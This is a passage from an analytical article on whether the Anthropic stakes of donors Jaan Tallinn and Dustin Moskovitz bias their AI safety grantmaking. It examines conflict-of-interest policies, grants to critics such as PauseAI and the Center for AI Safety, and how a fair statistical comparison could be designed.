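Opponents of AI regulation, by contrast, suspect that Anthropic encourages fear of AI in order to bring in rules that it can afford to follow and its rivals can't. Safety groups that spread the same fear would then be helping Anthropic, whatever their intentions. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", a charge that Dario Amodei rejected (Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025)). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya similarly read Amodei's call for slower progress as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic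 (24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026)).

Sacks and Palihapitiya were attacking the company, but Kevin Bass, a commentator on X, applied the charge to Moskovitz by name. Bass (2026) wrote that Moskovitz had put his Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, and that they had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He said the foundation's money supports both METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the Tarbell Center, which pays for journalism about AI. In his account, the same fortune therefore funds both the people who raise the alarm about AI and the testers who respond to it, and both would suffer if Anthropic failed. He concluded that METR can't assess Anthropic independently, and called for a congressional investigation.

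The donors see the shares as a way to pay for safety work. Tallinn's policy is to spend his AI profits on it, and Moskovitz says that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing". Their defenders can also point out that both men have publicly asked for things that would probably lower the shares' value.

### What the two men have said

Moskovitz told the New York Times, for its story on the day of the IPO, that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should "slow down and stop racing" (Jacobine).

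Tallinn went further in a BBC interview in early December, warning of extinction within a few years if humans lose control of AI and calling for a halt to training (Dina, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, 2026). His main worry was that AI is now helping to build more AI. A halt would give people time to take the next steps more carefully, and companies could keep existing models in use during it (Daily Baltic, *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction*, 2026).

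Tallinn also welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. His support for restricting a product of a company he partly owns is better evidence of independence than a general call to slow down, which an Anthropic shareholder could make in the hope that rivals would slow down more.

Neither statement seems to have cost the person who made it much money. Suppose Tallinn's interview raised the chance of a moratorium by one in 10,000, and a moratorium would halve Anthropic's share price. On a holding worth about $16.7 billion, his expected loss would be $835,000, or 0.005% of the stake. Speaking against one's financial interest is weak evidence of sincerity when the expected loss is so small. But by the same reasoning, Tallinn would gain very little by keeping quiet, so he is not very likely to deliberately protect the share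 price. He is more likely to come to think too well of Anthropic without noticing.

A critic like Sacks could reply that a moratorium would suit Anthropic, because it already has some of the best models and could keep selling them. A moratorium might well protect Anthropic's lead, but a long one would probably still hurt the shares, because investors valued the company at more than $1 trillion on the expectation of better models and far higher sales.

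Tallinn was about as direct before the IPO. In 2023 he complained that Anthropic had not signed the open letter calling for a pause, and he discussed a moratorium in Manifold's 2024 interview, *Jaan Tallinn*. In April 2026 he told Manifold that AI might stop needing humans and treat them the way humans have treated the species they drove extinct.

The Times article mentions several social media posts in which Moskovitz worried that Anthropic and AI were advancing too quickly for society to control, but it is unclear how much of this he said publicly while he was a board observer. If he said less then, money may not have been the reason, because observers usually have to keep what they hear confidential and he could have raised his concerns privately with Anthropic's directors.

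### What Moskovitz gave up

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit. Bass's claim that it is the Good Ventures Foundation is plausible but unconfirmed. American private foundations publish tax returns that list their investments, so the foundation's return for 2025 should show whether he is right.

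His figures for the stake's growth are also plausible. A rise from $500 million to $7.7 billion is about 15-fold, close to the rise in Anthropic's valuation from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. Because of dilution, the shares would have gained less than the valuation, so if the $500 million is correct, the $7.7 billion may be too high.

The transfer removes the prospect of private profit, and it is stronger than a promise to donate later because donors generally can't take back a completed gift. But the charitable budget still rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. US private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year. If the nonprofit is one of these and holds $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares, it would have to pay out about $385 million a year for those shares alone. For comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute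 $63.6 million in its main 2026 round.

If Anthropic's share price then halved, the nonprofit would have about $190 million less to give away each year. A donor who thinks his grants could help prevent a catastrophe might mind that more than losing the same amount of his own money. So the transfer removes the least bias from donors who believe most strongly in their own giving.

Tallinn does not appear to have made a comparable commitment, either by transferring his Anthropic shares or by making a binding pledge, so he could keep them or change his mind about spending the proceeds on safety. A 1% fall in the share price would reduce the value of his holding by about $167 million, more than two and a half times the amount in SFF's main round.

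### Rules on conflicts of interest

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* applies to its team members. Anyone who investigates grants must list the relationships and financial interests that could affect their work, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends how to handle each conflict. The investigator may have to tell the people who approve the grant, accept an independent reviewer, or withdraw. Staff can't trade shares on a restricted list or use confidential information to invest.

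These rules are sensible for employees, but the published policy doesn't cover the investments of the donors whose money Coefficient Giving helps to spend. A grant investigator with Anthropic shares would have to disclose a possible conflict, but the policy requires no similar disclosure of Moskovitz's much larger stake, or the nonprofit's, even though every investigator working on AI safety might have it in mind.

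SFF relies more on its method of choosing grants. Its recommenders, outside evaluators who change from round to round, estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender, and software combines the answers into a list of grants. The method favours applications that at least one recommender is excited about, so an applicant that attacks Anthropic doesn't need to win over every recommender. But Tallinn could make final adjustments in the 2024 round, and funders are free to make grants that the process did not endorse, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

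The announcement describes the method in detail but includes no conflict-of-interest policy. In at least one earlier round, recommenders declared their conflicts at the first meeting. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not join the rest of the discussion or recommend money for that applicant. Like Coefficient Giving's policy, these rules covered the evaluators but not the funder's shares.

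Tallinn has chosen some evaluators who are unlikely to protect Anthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon among that year's evaluators. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which wants governments to stop companies from building AI smarter than humans. The same round recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, so the two men had a conflict of interest of their own. The older rule would require them to stay out of the discussion of that grant, but the grant has nothing to do with Anthropic's share price.

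Some grantees also restrict whose money they accept. METR told Transformer that it doesn't take money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The Tarbell Center refuses donations from frontier labs and their employees. Neither rule covers an outside shareholder like Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 2026 grants from him of $807,000 to Tarbell and $775,000 to METR, and separately shows another $1.4 million for METR. Bass is therefore wrong to say METR is on Anthropic's payroll, but right that some safety groups depend partly on people who own Anthropic shares.

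### Grants to Anthropic's critics

Both men have funded groups that want Anthropic to stop what it is doing. In 2026 PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, was due to receive about $1 million from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz. Moskovitz's grant makes Elmore's explanation less likely, because he would hardly pay for the international organisation of Anthropic's opponents if he wanted to deprive them of money. It doesn't disprove her account of Coefficient Giving, since PauseAI Global is separate from her American group and the money came through SFF. Coefficient Giving's staff may have turned her down for other reasons, such as doubts about whether protests work.

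Moskovitz's largest grant in the same round, about $3 million, was for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, an online forum where people have published a lot of criticism of Anthropic. Both men also supported AI Safety Camp, the programme associated with Remmelt Ellen, after Ellen publicly criticised their investments.

The evidence from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more mixed. Tallinn gave him $200,000 in 2024 with no conditions, and he has served as an SFF recommender. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, praises the company for taking "bold stands" at substantial cost and calls its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. The praise could be read as a sign of softened criticism, but he also argues that AI regulation Anthropic drafted was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. That argument fits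 poorly with Bass's theory that people who share Anthropic's funders help it get the rules it wants.

METR has also criticised Anthropic. In November 2026 it reviewed the company's August risk report and concluded that Anthropic had understated how much its AI progress was speeding up. Similarly, Transformer published Elmore's accusation against Coefficient Giving even though Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses.

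It is harder to find a group that withheld criticism of Anthropic because of these donors. Outsiders rarely learn that an organisation has decided not to publish a critical report, and its staff may never admit to themselves that money was the reason. The visible cases will therefore make grantees look more independent than they are.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a much harsher attack. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected to Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its commitment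 to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

Tallinn has been a substantial funder of the centre and of its Action Fund, a sister organisation that does political work. SFF's records list about $7.6 million from him since the second half of 2023:

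| Period | Center for AI Safety | Action Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $909,000 | $420,000 |
| 2024 | $2,446,000 | $2,621,000 |
| 2025 | $289,000 | $772,000 |
| 2026 | $135,000, plus $357,000 shown separately | none listed |

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, also lists Tallinn as a member of the centre's board. If that is still correct, an organisation he helps govern attacked Anthropic at about the worst possible time for its shareholders.

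Moskovitz isn't named beside the centre's 2026 grant, but his money had supported the centre through Open Philanthropy, which gave it roughly $9 million for general support in 2022 and 2023. So both donors had helped fund the organisation behind the statement.

This is strong evidence against the idea that nobody who takes the donors' money dares to attack Anthropic. It doesn't show how a smaller group, or one that still depended on the donors, would behave. Tallinn's listed grants had fallen sharply by 2026, so the centre had less of his money to lose. The fall began in 2025, well before the statement, so it can't have been a punishment for it. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, so these donors are not the only possible source of bias.

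Other people in AI safety turned against Anthropic around the same time. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the IPO. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it was still trying to make companies compete on safety. If the donors' money was holding back criticism in general, its effect was limited by November 2026.

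### What a fair comparison would need

More examples won't resolve the dispute, because each side can explain away the other's. People who suspect the donors can say they fund a few critics for appearances, since the $1.5 million for PauseAI Global was little more than 2% of SFF's main 2026 round. When a critic fails to get a grant, people who trust the donors can say the application was weak.

To test whether critics of Anthropic were more likely to be rejected, a researcher would need to start with everyone who applied, including those the donors turned down. People who didn't know which applicants were funded could then sort them by what they had said about Anthropic and rate the quality of their proposals. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* shows that this kind of sorting is manageable. It sorted a year of SFF's grants by subject and found that 86% of the money went to AI. But it covers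 only successful applicants, so it can't show whether critics fared worse.

The researcher would also need to compare the two investors with funders who own no Anthropic shares. Suppose Tallinn and Moskovitz backed 30% of ordinary applicants and 20% of Anthropic's critics, while the other funders backed 30% and 25%. Funders with no stake in Anthropic would then have a five-point gap too, perhaps because some critics propose projects that are hard to carry out. Only the other five points of Tallinn and Moskovitz's ten-point gap could be a sign of bias.

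A researcher would need about 290 applications from critics and 290 from others to have an 80% chance of detecting even the full ten-point gap by the usual statistical standards. SFF lists about 115 grants for 2026, and only a small share are for groups that openly oppose Anthropic, so the study would probably have to combine several years and several funders.

To find out whether grantees censor themselves, a researcher would have to compare their published work before and after they received money. Because a group might criticise all AI companies less as it grows more cautious, the researcher could also check whether it treats similar failings at Anthropic and OpenAI the same way. Neither comparison would detect people who never apply because they expect to be refused. Interviews might reach some of them, particularly if the researcher had no funding from either donor.
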